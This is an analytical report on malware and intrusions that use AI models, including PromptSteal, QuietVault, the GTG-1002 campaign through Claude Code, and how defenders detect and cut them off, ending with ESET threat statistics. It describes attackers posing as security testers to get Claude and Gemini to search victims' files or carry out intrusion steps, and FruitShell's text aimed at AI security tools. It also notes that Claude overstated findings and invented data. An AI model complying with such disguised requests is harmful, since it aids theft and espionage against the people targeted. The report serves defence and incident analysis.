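Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders had taken over email accounts and wrote to executive government authorities while posing as ministry officials. The emails had an archive attached, which contained a program that CERT-UA named LameHug. Google calls it PromptSteal, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, treats the two names as the same software.

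According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency that runs CERT-UA, the program gathers information about the computer's hardware, running processes and network connections. It then searches the user's documents, downloads and desktop folders for Office, PDF and text files, and sends what it finds to the attackers. Google says the program poses as an image generator and guides the user through making pictures while it works in the background.

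PromptSteal gets the commands for these tasks from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. It reaches the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Google's analysts think it probably uses stolen access tokens to do so. The model returns short Windows commands, which PromptSteal runs without checking.

The model contributed little, because the attackers had already decided what information to collect, where to search and which types of file to copy, and they put all of this into the requests. The model only turned their instructions into commands, which a programmer could have written in advance. Unlike PromptLock, PromptSteal does not use the model to judge which files are valuable. Leaving the commands out of the file may have made it look less suspicious, but it also made the program dependent on an outside service that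 could cut it off. The developers evidently thought the design was worth pursuing, since Google later found samples that were better disguised and contacted the attackers' server in a different way.

There is good evidence that attackers used PromptSteal on real targets, because both the Ukrainian authorities and Google reported it. Google's analysts say they saw it in June, a month before the emails that CERT-UA investigated, and that it was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. MITRE's entry, which calls it LameHug, describes it more broadly as the first known malware to integrate AI directly into its attack workflow, but MalTerminal, described in SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, is older. MalTerminal doesn't contradict Google's claim, because there is no evidence that anyone used it on victims.

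Officials received the program, but it is unclear how much damage it did. Neither SSSCIP nor Google gives the number of infected computers or stolen documents.

CERT-UA and Google also differ in how confidently they attribute the activity to APT28, a hacking group that SSSCIP describes as controlled by Russian special services. CERT-UA made the link "with moderate confidence", while Google made it without qualification and did not explain its greater certainty. ESET, which calls the group Sednit, kept CERT-UA's qualification.

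### QuietVault and the s1ngularity attack

QuietVault reached far more people. It was part of a supply-chain attack, in which attackers tamper with software that their victims already trust. In this case, they tampered with Nx, a set of tools for building programs, which developers install from an online registry called npm. The attack is known as "s1ngularity", after the label the malware gave to the collections of stolen data.

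In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal its npm publishing token. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. Nx has about 6 million installs a week, so even a short exposure put many developers at risk.

Once installed, the packages ran a script that searched the computer for passwords, access tokens and similar credentials. *s1ngularity* (2025), an early analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the script ran only on Linux and macOS. The script also changed the user's settings so that opening a new command window would shut down the computer. It then used the victim's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, to post the stolen data publicly.

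QuietVault differed from conventional malware by using AI assistants that developers had installed for their own work. These assistants take typed instructions and can read files on the computer. The script looked for Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it had the assistant search for files that might be worth stealing. The attackers did not need an AI account of their own.

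Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the most detailed count of the damage and divides the attack into three phases. In the first, the attackers published secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different secrets that investigators verified as working. In the second, they used stolen GitHub tokens to break into at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations, and made more than 6,700 private repositories (code collections) public. Over 700 of these belonged to one organisation. In the third, which began on 31 August, they used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

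These totals are probably too low, because other people may have run the malware without it publishing anything from their machines. More than 24 hours after GitHub took down the stolen data, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked, leaving many victims exposed. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Wiz notified more than 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it.

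### What the AI search added to the theft

Wiz also measured how well the AI search performed, using data it had collected from over a thousand of the 1,700 cases. To succeed, the search needed a working assistant on the victim's side that agreed to help and then found something valuable, and many attempts failed at each of these steps.

About half had at least one of the three assistants, most often Claude. Some of these assistants were not set up properly or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon's assistant, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but by default it could read only certain folders, which blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, an assistant searched only the folder containing Nx, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files.

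The AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. More than 20,000 files were stolen from 225 users, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them, under 5% of the 2,000 or more that leaked in the first phase. The malware's ordinary code had taken the rest directly. Early versions of the malware had the AI assistants look for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful wallet theft.

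The attackers changed their instructions to the assistants during those four hours, apparently to get better results, but some models refused because the attackers had presented the search as authorised security testing. ESET wrote that malware creators often disguise their prompts as questions from security researchers, students in hacking contests or academics. In Google's examples of this, however, people typed the requests to Gemini themselves rather than putting them inside malware.

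The worst consequences of s1ngularity did not depend on AI, because the second phase required GitHub tokens, which the malware's non-AI code collected from every victim whose data it published. QuietVault meets the definition of AI-powered malware, but the attack would have looked much the same without the AI. The attack is better evidence that criminals are willing to try AI than that AI helps them.

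Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes how QuietVault led to a breach at one company. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on, which updated itself and ran the malware. QuietVault stole the employee's GitHub token, and within 72 hours a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 had used it to gain full administrative control of the company's cloud systems. The group copied files, shut down servers and databases that the business relied on, and made its internal code public. The company noticed the breach after three days and quickly removed the group.

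According to a chart in Google's report, AI helped the malware obtain the employee's tokens, but the report's text states only that QuietVault stole the token and used the AI tool to "attempt" a search. Wiz's analysis supports the text, since it found that the malware extracted GitHub tokens with ordinary code. The Hacker News (2026) article on the same break-in quotes the security company Socket, which calls this kind of attack AI-assisted. QuietVault is AI-powered by the narrow definition, but "AI-assisted" better reflects how little the AI mattered.

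### The espionage campaign run through Claude

AI did much more of the work in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. ESET's summary describes the attackers only as aligned with China.

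The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Some news coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by stating that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. SC Media put the success rate at about 10% to 17%, which assumes that a handful means three to five. The low rate could mean that defences worked or that the AI-driven method was not very effective.

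The attackers had built a program that divided an intrusion into small tasks and passed them to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. After a person entered a target, Claude examined its systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. After that, Claude tested stolen credentials, explored the network and sorted the data by its intelligence value. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. Claude cooperated because the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and each task looked harmless by itself.

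Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. Its shorter web summary applied the same figure to the whole campaign, with people needed at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. That is a broader claim, because tactical work excludes choosing the targets and building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build the framework, which was the hardest part of the system, and that this was why the company did not call the operation "fully automatic". He estimated that the intrusions would have taken a team of about ten without the AI.

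The evidence for the percentage is also thin. Anthropic based it on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation or explain what counts as a unit of work. Anthropic first wrote in the summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak, but corrected this within a day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ESET similarly concluded that human expertise had remained essential.

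The campaign counts as an AI-assisted attack rather than AI-powered malware because Anthropic did not describe any program on a victim's computer that contacted a model. Claude mostly directed open-source tools that security testers also use. The distinction is narrow, since the attackers' framework was itself harmful software that queried an AI model while running. But the prompts were in that framework and in Anthropic's records, not in a file left on a victim's machine.

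### Criticism of Anthropic's account

That is also why outsiders found the account hard to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack quotes a security specialist, writing as djnn, who similarly complained that hardly anything in the report could be verified.

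Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Those organisations can use the findings for defence, but the private sharing does not help other researchers judge whether the account is accurate.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more detail. She pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, or how often people had stepped in. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is a partial answer, though he gave no basis for it.

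Academics who spoke to Live Science for *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how new the operation was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and called the operation "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. She thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the individual attacks were trivial but thought it was new for AI to largely coordinate them. Mitrokotsa's description fits Anthropic's own account of the approval steps quite well, so the dispute is partly about whether "autonomous" is the right word.

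Some critics did not believe the account or questioned why Anthropic had published it. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get refusals. But Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often it complied. Claude's cooperation is also less surprising given Wiz's finding that it refused only about a quarter of QuietVault's requests, although an intrusion involves much more than those requests did.

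Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Both sides had an interest in the matter. Meta published open-source models, and Anthropic's report recommends Claude for cyber defence, but these interests don't settle whether Anthropic's account is true.

Outsiders also could not confirm the link to China. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it reached that conclusion and that no government had publicly supported it at the time. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further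 evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could use a private one, and suggested that the attackers might have wanted to be noticed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated has since adopted the same way of working. It includes indicators of compromise, which partly addresses the earlier complaint, but they concern other operations. The details Easterly requested about GTG-1002 are still missing.

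### The cases compared

Google's list also included FruitShell, which does not query a model. It is a publicly available program that connects an infected computer to an attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the computer. Google had seen it used in real operations but did not name the attackers or victims. Three of the five programs on Google's list had appeared in attacks, and two of those, PromptSteal and QuietVault, are AI-powered in the narrow sense that they query a model.

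| Name | First seen | Role of the model | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | June 2025 | Gemini rewrites the program's code | Experimental, no known victims | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| PromptSteal (LameHug) | June 2025 by Google, July by CERT-UA | A hosted Qwen model writes commands for collecting data | Used against Ukrainian government bodies, losses not published | Google Threat Intelligence Group, SSSCIP |
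| QuietVault | August 2025 | AI assistants on the victim's computer search for files | Used in s1ngularity, which exposed secrets of over 1,700 users | Google Threat Intelligence Group, Wiz |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | An open-weight OpenAI model writes the attack scripts | University prototype | ESET |
| FruitShell | 2025 | None; it carries text aimed at AI-based security tools | Used in attacks, victims not named | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
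| GTG-1002 campaign | September 2025 | Claude carries out stages of intrusions for human operators | AI-assisted attack on about 30 organisations, a handful breached | Anthropic |

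## Is AI-powered malware harder to detect and stop?

In its threat report, ESET argued that variants of PromptLock are more difficult to detect because the model's scripts differ each time. Security products have no fixed pattern to match in such scripts. In February 2026, Anscombe made a stronger claim, quoted by Gibson, that this kind of attack is "very hard to detect" because the model writes new code instead of disguising old code.

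Cherepanov was more careful, writing in a comment in the threat report that such malware could severely complicate detection "if properly implemented". In the ESET interview, he said that products can flag the main program, which does not change, and this is the main objection to the argument.

Raz and colleagues at NYU made the boldest claim, writing that the program's code and behaviour differ on every run, "rendering traditional defenses ineffective". But they did not test the prototype against any security product, and only the scripts change between runs.

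### How changing code affects detection

A static signature lets a security product block a file before anyone runs it. But somebody has to have seen the malware first, and a change to the matching part of the file can break the match. Signatures work particularly poorly against scripts that a model writes during an attack, because those scripts don't exist yet when the product scans the file, and the next run will produce different ones.

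Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does on a machine. The product watches which files a program opens, which other programs it starts and which servers it contacts, and steps in if the combination looks like an attack. Changing the code matters much less here. Two scripts can differ in every line, but if both encrypt a document, both have to open it, scramble the contents and save the result. The differences Raz and colleagues describe between their scripts were in how the code prepared encryption keys or converted data, not in what it did to the files.

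A model can also vary the malware's behaviour. But PromptLock's model could select only from actions the researchers had set in advance, so a defender knows roughly what to look for.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour is a good basis for detection, though it comes from malware in general. In tests for *Trident* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro read reports of what programs had done in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing suspicious software, and identified 96.2% of the malware. It also raised false alarms, which the researchers tried to reduce by having Gemini turn the telltale behaviours into fixed detection rules. They obtained 13,998 rules from 4,307 pieces of malware. Many of the rules duplicated one another because different malware often does the same things, and behavioural detection relies on this overlap.

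*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that existing methods caught all 12 AI-related samples that reached the company's customers' computers. These samples were programs that AI had helped to write or that came with AI-themed lures, and none was known to query a model.

TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* concludes that defenders need to replace static tools with software that can spot a broader range of unusual activity. It makes sense to add such software but keep the static tools, because AI-powered malware still has parts that a signature can match.

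### The parts that stay the same

In PromptLock's case, the largest such part is the main program. When ESET (2025) announced the discovery, it gave the Linux samples the detection name Linux/Filecoder.PromptLock.A and the Windows samples WinGo/Filecoder.PromptLock.A. "Filecoder" is ESET's term for ransomware that encrypts files, and the final letter identifies the variant. The names show that ESET could identify the program even though its scripts keep changing. The company did not explain how its products recognise the samples, so a simple signature may not be enough.

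Prompts can also help defenders find malware. Malware that queries a model has to contain its instructions or fetch them from somewhere, and it usually needs an access key if it uses a commercial service. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro agree with ESET that signatures fail against code generated during an attack, but they found they could search for prompts and keys instead. Each AI company's keys have a recognisable format, and the researchers found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys in a year of VirusTotal uploads.

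Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that most of those files were legitimate programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake. A key alone is therefore a poor sign of malware. The researchers found MalTerminal by also looking for prompts and having a language model judge whether the instructions were malicious.

Cisco's security research arm, Talos, released CAIRN, a free tool for similar searches, in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), CAIRN examines only information about files, so an analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware. It sorts files into three tiers. Files in the lowest tier merely contain text related to AI, those in the middle have a combination of traces suggesting that the AI part works, and those in the highest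 belong to confirmed malware families. CAIRN also counts text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, like that in FruitShell, as a trace, so an attempt to avoid analysis can help investigators find the file.

Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that Ryan Fetterman, who led the work, expected to find dozens of documented cases of malware with AI built in but found only nine families, several of them researchers' proofs of concept. Months of searching with CAIRN added about 20 samples that nobody had publicly reported. The searches show that specialists can find traces of AI-powered malware in a database, but they are weaker evidence that a security product on an office computer would stop it in time.

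PromptFlux threatens this approach most directly because it was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code, although every copy would still have carried a key and instructions that analysts could search for. Tony Gee, a consultant at the British company 3B Data Security, doubts that the idea worked. Citing the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, he argues that PromptFlux relies on Gemini to work out how to avoid antivirus software, and that Gemini can't do so. His view fits Google's finding that the program was unfinished, but it concerns 2025, when PromptFlux was using a model from the older Gemini 1.5 series, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

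### What the VirusTotal figures show

For *AI Autopsy*, an article in the trade publication Assured Intelligence, Kate O'Flaherty (2025) asked Gee and other specialists how worried defenders should be about the malware in Google's November 2025 report. Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 told her that more than a third of leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PromptLock and more than half detected QuietVault.

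The figure given for PromptLock may be for PromptFlux instead. Kraemer cited Google's researchers as saying that PromptLock was in development and testing, but Google Threat Intelligence Group used almost those words about PromptFlux in its report and described PromptLock as a proof of concept. The names are easy to confuse, and it is unclear from the article which program Kraemer had looked up.

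Kraemer offered the figure as reassurance, although "more than a third" could also mean that most of the scanners missed the program. Neither reading is reliable, because a VirusTotal count shows only how many products recognised a particular file on a particular day. Here the file is the main program, not the scripts that worried Anscombe, so the count supports Cherepanov's point that products can recognise the part that doesn't change.

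A low detection count on VirusTotal can understate how many products would have stopped an attack. A scanner on VirusTotal mainly checks the file it receives, while the same company's product on a customer's computer can also monitor what the program does and block it later.

A detection count taken long after malware appears can make it look easier to detect than it was at first. O'Flaherty's article appeared on 25 November 2025, about three months after PromptLock and QuietVault became public, so security companies had had time to study the samples and add them to their products. A count taken in November cannot show how many products would have recognised QuietVault during the four hours in August when people could install it.

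The figures also lack a baseline. To show that AI makes malware harder to detect, someone would have to scan similar conventional malware that had been public for equally long. David Sancho, a senior threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty that the programs on Google's list were "not particularly more difficult to detect", but this was his expert opinion rather than a test result.

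### One quiet run on a company server

Raz and colleagues at NYU ran their prototype in a sandbox that imitated a company's Linux server. They measured how it looked from outside by recording processor activity, disk activity, network traffic and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). In this run, the larger model refused to help read the sensitive files but then encrypted nine of them.

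Encryption began after about 75 seconds. Network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second throughout, and processor and disk activity was low apart from a few spikes. The system calls looked like those of any program written in Go. The researchers saw none of the usual signs of ransomware, such as a program reading and rewriting large amounts of data, and concluded that an attack like this could go unnoticed.

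The attack most likely left so faint a trace because the prototype encrypted only nine of the hundreds of files on the machine. A conventional program with a list of the same nine files would probably have been just as hard to notice, so the choice of files kept the attack quiet, rather than the use of a model to write the code. Encrypting so few files also limited the damage, since the victim would have kept everything else.

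A single run with one model on one system is weak evidence. The researchers wanted to learn whether the traces of an attack remain stable, which one run cannot show. They did not record conventional ransomware in the same sandbox for comparison. They also did not test the prototype against a security product, so the claim that it would go "unnoticed" is a prediction.

The recording was incomplete as well. It showed the program reading files but not writing to them, although the program had overwritten nine. The researchers plotted only the 15 most frequent kinds of system call, which may be why the writes are missing. They also attributed the largest spike to background activity unrelated to the attack. If their instruments missed file changes that they knew had happened, the low level of activity recorded is weak evidence that a security product would miss those changes too.

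The network activity in the trace would help a defender, because it rose and fell with the program's requests to the model. For about 12 seconds, while the model was refusing to extract the files' contents, the program kept sending requests and produced a steady stream of traffic. The amount of data was tiny, but in many organisations it is unusual for a company server to suddenly start sending repeated requests to an AI model.

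### Who can cut the malware off

These requests are also a weakness because the malware stops working properly if they go unanswered. After finding PromptFlux, Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, and Google used what it learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. Sancho told O'Flaherty that new infections were already ineffective as a result. He expects the same to happen to later programs and considers the approach weak because malware that depends on another company's service is more likely to fail.

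Sancho's argument is convincing for PromptFlux but not for everything on Google's list. He mistakenly described all the samples as calling Gemini. The malware families reach their models in different ways, which determines who can stop them.

| Malware | Where the model runs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Google's Gemini service | Google, by disabling the account or key |
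| PromptSteal | Hugging Face | Hugging Face or the owner of the stolen token, by cancelling it |
| QuietVault | AI services, through assistants on the victim's computer | No attacker account to disable; the model may refuse |
| PromptLock | A server the attacker controls | No AI company; defenders can block the server |

PromptLock's design avoids the AI provider entirely, but an attacker who hosts a model needs a server that defenders could find and block, as they have long done with the servers criminals use to send commands to malware. Defenders are reluctant to block a commercial AI service because their own staff may use it, but the company that runs the service can close the attacker's account.

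Attackers have continued to experiment with commercial AI services. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported HonestCue, a new malware family that uses Gemini to write code for downloading and running further malware. In September, Cisco Talos described ClosedQuorum, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It chooses its next action from a fixed list by a vote among four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini). Fetterman (2026) calls it the first reported implant (malware that stays on a computer to carry out further actions) in which AI, rather than a human operator, chooses the next step.

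Because the program uses four providers, no single company can be sure of stopping it. But SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports Fetterman's view that refusals, request limits, badly formatted answers and closed accounts could all slow or halt an attack. The copy Talos examined contained dummy keys, so the researchers never saw it complete an attack, and they found no evidence that anyone had used it on victims.

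A shut-off also comes too late for the first victims, because the provider has to learn about the malware before it can act. Closing an account can prevent further attacks but doesn't recover stolen documents. Russian state hackers had already sent PromptSteal to Ukrainian officials when the authorities disclosed it in July 2025.

### What defenders can do

Raz and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files, and control which AI services their computers can contact. They also recommend that AI developers train their models to recognise abuse more reliably. The researchers did not test any of these measures against the prototype.

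Decoy files, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open, look particularly well suited to detecting malware like PromptLock. Opening one marks a program as suspicious, whatever its code looks like. PromptLock's model picks its targets from a list of files, so it would probably pick a decoy whose name suggests valuable contents. Monitoring real files is harder because employees and backup programs open them all the time.

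Controlling connections to AI services is less effective in organisations that use more AI. Sancho pointed out that where nobody uses Gemini, a program contacting it is a clear warning. Such workplaces are becoming rarer. CNews' *В SIEM Alertix появилось правило для обнаружения кибератак с использованием языковых моделей* (2026), an article on a Russian security product, notes that requests to ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Gemini may be part of normal business and that blocking them could disrupt other software.

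The product's maker, NGR Softlab, therefore looks for a sequence of events. Its Alertix system collects activity records from an organisation's computers. In October 2026 the company added a rule that raises an alert when a program contacts an AI model and then tries to read the part of Windows's memory where login details may be stored. Either event alone could be innocent, but few ordinary programs need to do both. The rule does not rely on recognising a particular file, so it could catch malware that nobody has seen before. NGR Softlab's announcement included no figures for detections or false alarms.

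According to SC Media, Cisco Talos researchers likewise suggest watching for an unfamiliar Windows program that contacts AI services, especially if it sends similar requests to several models within a short time. They would combine this with signs of known malware techniques on the same computer.

Gee thinks organisations should first deal with more basic problems. He told O'Flaherty that large companies still lose months to attackers who phone a help desk and ask for a password reset. His recommendations include strong passwords, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone, software that monitors behaviour on each computer, and a fast response to incidents. Cherepanov's advice to the public in the ESET interview was also basic and included regular backups. Backups work equally well against file-encrypting malware whether a person or a model wrote it, but they don't help against theft,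 which was the purpose of both PromptSteal and QuietVault.

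## How much of the threat in ESET's figures came from AI?

ESET gave no detection count for AI-powered malware, so the report's figures can't show how much of the threat came from AI. None of its ten sets of charts, on subjects such as Android malware, ransomware and email threats, covers AI. The AI chapter describes individual cases instead. A count would probably have been tiny, since in the following half-year ESET registered only one detection of PromptSpy, an AI-powered malware it had newly discovered.

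ESET put "AI-driven attacks on the rise" in the headline of its December announcement. CIR Magazine's *Warning as AI-driven attacks and NFC threats on the rise* used similar wording and listed ESET's increases for investment scams, ransomware victims and contactless-payment malware. ESET connected only the investment scams with AI, though a reader could easily take all three increases as measurements of the AI threat.

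### The figures beside the AI claim

Detections of Android malware that abuses contactless payments rose 87% between the first and second halves of 2025. Growth had slowed sharply from the previous half-year, when detections rose more than thirtyfold as this kind of malware was only starting to spread. ESET described criminals moving into new countries and finding better ways to trick people. In Brazil, for example, they set up fake Google Play pages with invented reviews. Victims installed what looked like a bank's app, held their card against the phone and typed in their PIN, and the app passed the details to a thief. In April 2026, after the period these figures cover, ESET reported finding emoji typical of AI-written code in one variant.

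CloudEyE, the rented program that delivers other malware, rose almost thirtyfold to more than 100,000 detections, so it must have started from only a few thousand. ESET attributes the rise to criminals often changing their preferred tool for hiding malware, with CloudEyE the latest choice. Much of the increase came from email campaigns in Central and Eastern Europe in September and October, and about a third of the attempts were in Poland. The senders wrote in each country's language and often used hijacked business accounts. AI could have helped with the translation, but ESET reported no sign that it had.

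Lumma Stealer detections, by contrast, fell 86%, from more than 60,000 to fewer than 9,000. Its operators rebuilt their servers after the disruption in May, but in September somebody reportedly stole their Telegram accounts, and a website published what it claimed were their names and addresses. Police action and quarrels among criminals can change detection figures far more than any new technology.

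ESET projected 40% more publicly named ransomware victims in 2025 than in 2024. It gave no single cause, but described gangs competing for partners after a leading group collapsed, and new tools for switching off security software. In the AI chapter, ESET forecast that AI will automate parts of ransomware attacks. But the hundreds of cases it analysed in 2025 were "hands-on-keyboard" attacks, which a person directed inside the victim's network.

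Google's investigators also found mostly familiar methods. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) report that attackers got in, or probably got in, through software flaws in a third of the 2025 ransomware cases they examined. They also mention gangs that offer AI features to their partners, including a chat tool that helps with negotiations. Such a tool might make a gang more efficient, but a count of victims would not show it as a separate cause.

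### Nomani, the one measured threat with a clear AI element

Besides fake investments, some Nomani advertisements promote worthless medical products. The advertisements lead to a form that asks for contact details, and scammers then phone the people who fill it in. Some victims later get calls from a second group posing as Europol or another police force.

ESET found that the deepfakes had improved over the year, with higher resolution, more natural movement and breathing, and sound that matched the picture better. Scammers also used AI-generated images to tie their stories to the news. One Czech example paired an image of two prominent politicians fighting with a story that the government was investing road-building money through the scam platform. ESET also found symbols in the code of some scam pages that suggest language models wrote parts of them.

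Detections rose 62% in 2025 compared with 2024 and reached hundreds of thousands. ESET blocked more than 64,000 different web addresses. But detections were 37% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first. If the first half is set at 100, the second half is 63 and the year's total is 163. Dividing 163 by 1.62 gives about 101 for 2024, so the first half of 2025 had about as many detections as all of 2024.

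ESET's summaries play down that 37% drop in detections. The report's foreword describes the trend as "declining slightly" in the second half, and the ESET release for South Africa says that the pace of growth "slowed slightly", when detections had in fact fallen.

The drop also shows why the 62% is a poor measure of AI's effect, since detections fell in the same period that ESET reported better deepfakes. Fewer people may have encountered the scams, and ESET called the fall "a hint of improvement". Banks and police had put more effort into warning the public and taking down fraudulent sites.

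But the scammers had also become better at hiding. They cut campaigns to a few hours and showed harmless pages to visitors who did not fit their target profile. They also made more use of the forms and surveys social networks offer advertisers. A victim who enters a phone number in one of those forms never visits a scam website, so a security product has no scam address to block. Some of the drop in detections may therefore be due to scams that ESET could no longer see.

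Advertising platforms also affect the number of Nomani advertisements. ESET cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported that Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and that it banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" but did not give a corrected figure. Changing the 95% threshold could raise or lower the number of Nomani advertisements even if the AI used to make them stayed the same.

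In this scam, a deepfake may get a victim to leave a phone number, but a person often has to persuade them to hand over money. Ondřej Novotný, a detection engineer at ESET, pointed to the call centres' growing use of native speakers, which makes the calls more convincing.

### The deepfakes described in February

At the February presentation, Allan Juma gave African examples of the same kind of deception. Gibson reports that he described a deepfake of the Kenyan president announcing a cryptocurrency, so believable that it appeared on the news as fact. A similar video was online for several hours before the Ugandan elections. Juma said the people responsible had also taken over a former Brazilian president's account.

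ESET's Kenyan release mentions only "a prominent Kenyan political figure". The incident probably involved Raila Odinga, a former prime minister rather than the president. TechCabal's *Crypto project used Kenya’s ex-prime minister to promote token in deepfake scandal* (2025) reports that Odinga's verified X account posted a video on 18 September 2025 in which he seemed to endorse a new "Kenya Token". The post soon disappeared. Mwanaspoti's *How Raila deepfake exposes digital weak spot, sparks AI alarm* reports that hackers had taken over the account, which had about 4.9 million followers.

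The Brazilian case matches an incident from January 2025. *Scammers Hack Former Brazilian President’s Social Media to Promote Meme Coin* (Manning, 2025) describes how hackers used Jair Bolsonaro's account to advertise a token called BRAZIL. Its price rose more than 10,000% within minutes, and the hackers made over $1.3 million. TechCabal reports that the following month, scammers took over the account of the Tanzanian billionaire Mohammed Dewji, posted a deepfake of him and raised nearly $1.48 million.

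These cases show that scammers in Africa are using deepfakes, but it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The scammers in Kenya and Tanzania had both a fake video and a genuine account, and followers might have believed a written message from the same account. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar frauds with and without a deepfake. The incidents also do not help explain the 62%, because ESET did not say whether its Nomani detections included any of them.

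### A worked example: the 40% rise in ransomware victims

The ransomware projection is the easiest of the headline figures to check. ESET took the data from ecrime.ch, which monitors the leak sites where gangs name their victims. The data included 6,937 victims in 2025, over 1,700 more than in all of 2024. The 2024 total was therefore at most about 5,237, and the rise so far was about 32% (1,700 / 5,237).

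The report's statistics run to the end of November, which leaves one month to estimate. Victims averaged 631 a month over those 11 months, a rate that gives about 7,568 for the full year, 45% more than in 2024. ESET's 40% increase corresponds to about 7,330, which would mean fewer than 400 victims in December. ESET did not explain its method, but its count may have included part of December. If the count ran to about 11 December, five days before ESET published the report, the same calculation gives 40%.

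Both projections were too low. The 7,826 victims that Juma cited in February were about 50% more than in 2024. Figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, agree. *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026) gives the same percentage, and *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Invezz, 2026) puts the total at nearly 8,000. The projections may have fallen short because December was unusually busy or because ecrime.ch added earlier victims afterwards.

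Other trackers found smaller increases. Comparitech published its own count in *Ransomware roundup*. Infosecurity Magazine reported Ransomware.live's results in *Top Ransomware Trends of 2025* and Searchlight Cyber's in *Record Number of Ransomware Victims and Groups in 2025*, and Cybersecurity Dive reported Bitsight's.

| Tracker | Victims or attacks counted in 2025 | Increase from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
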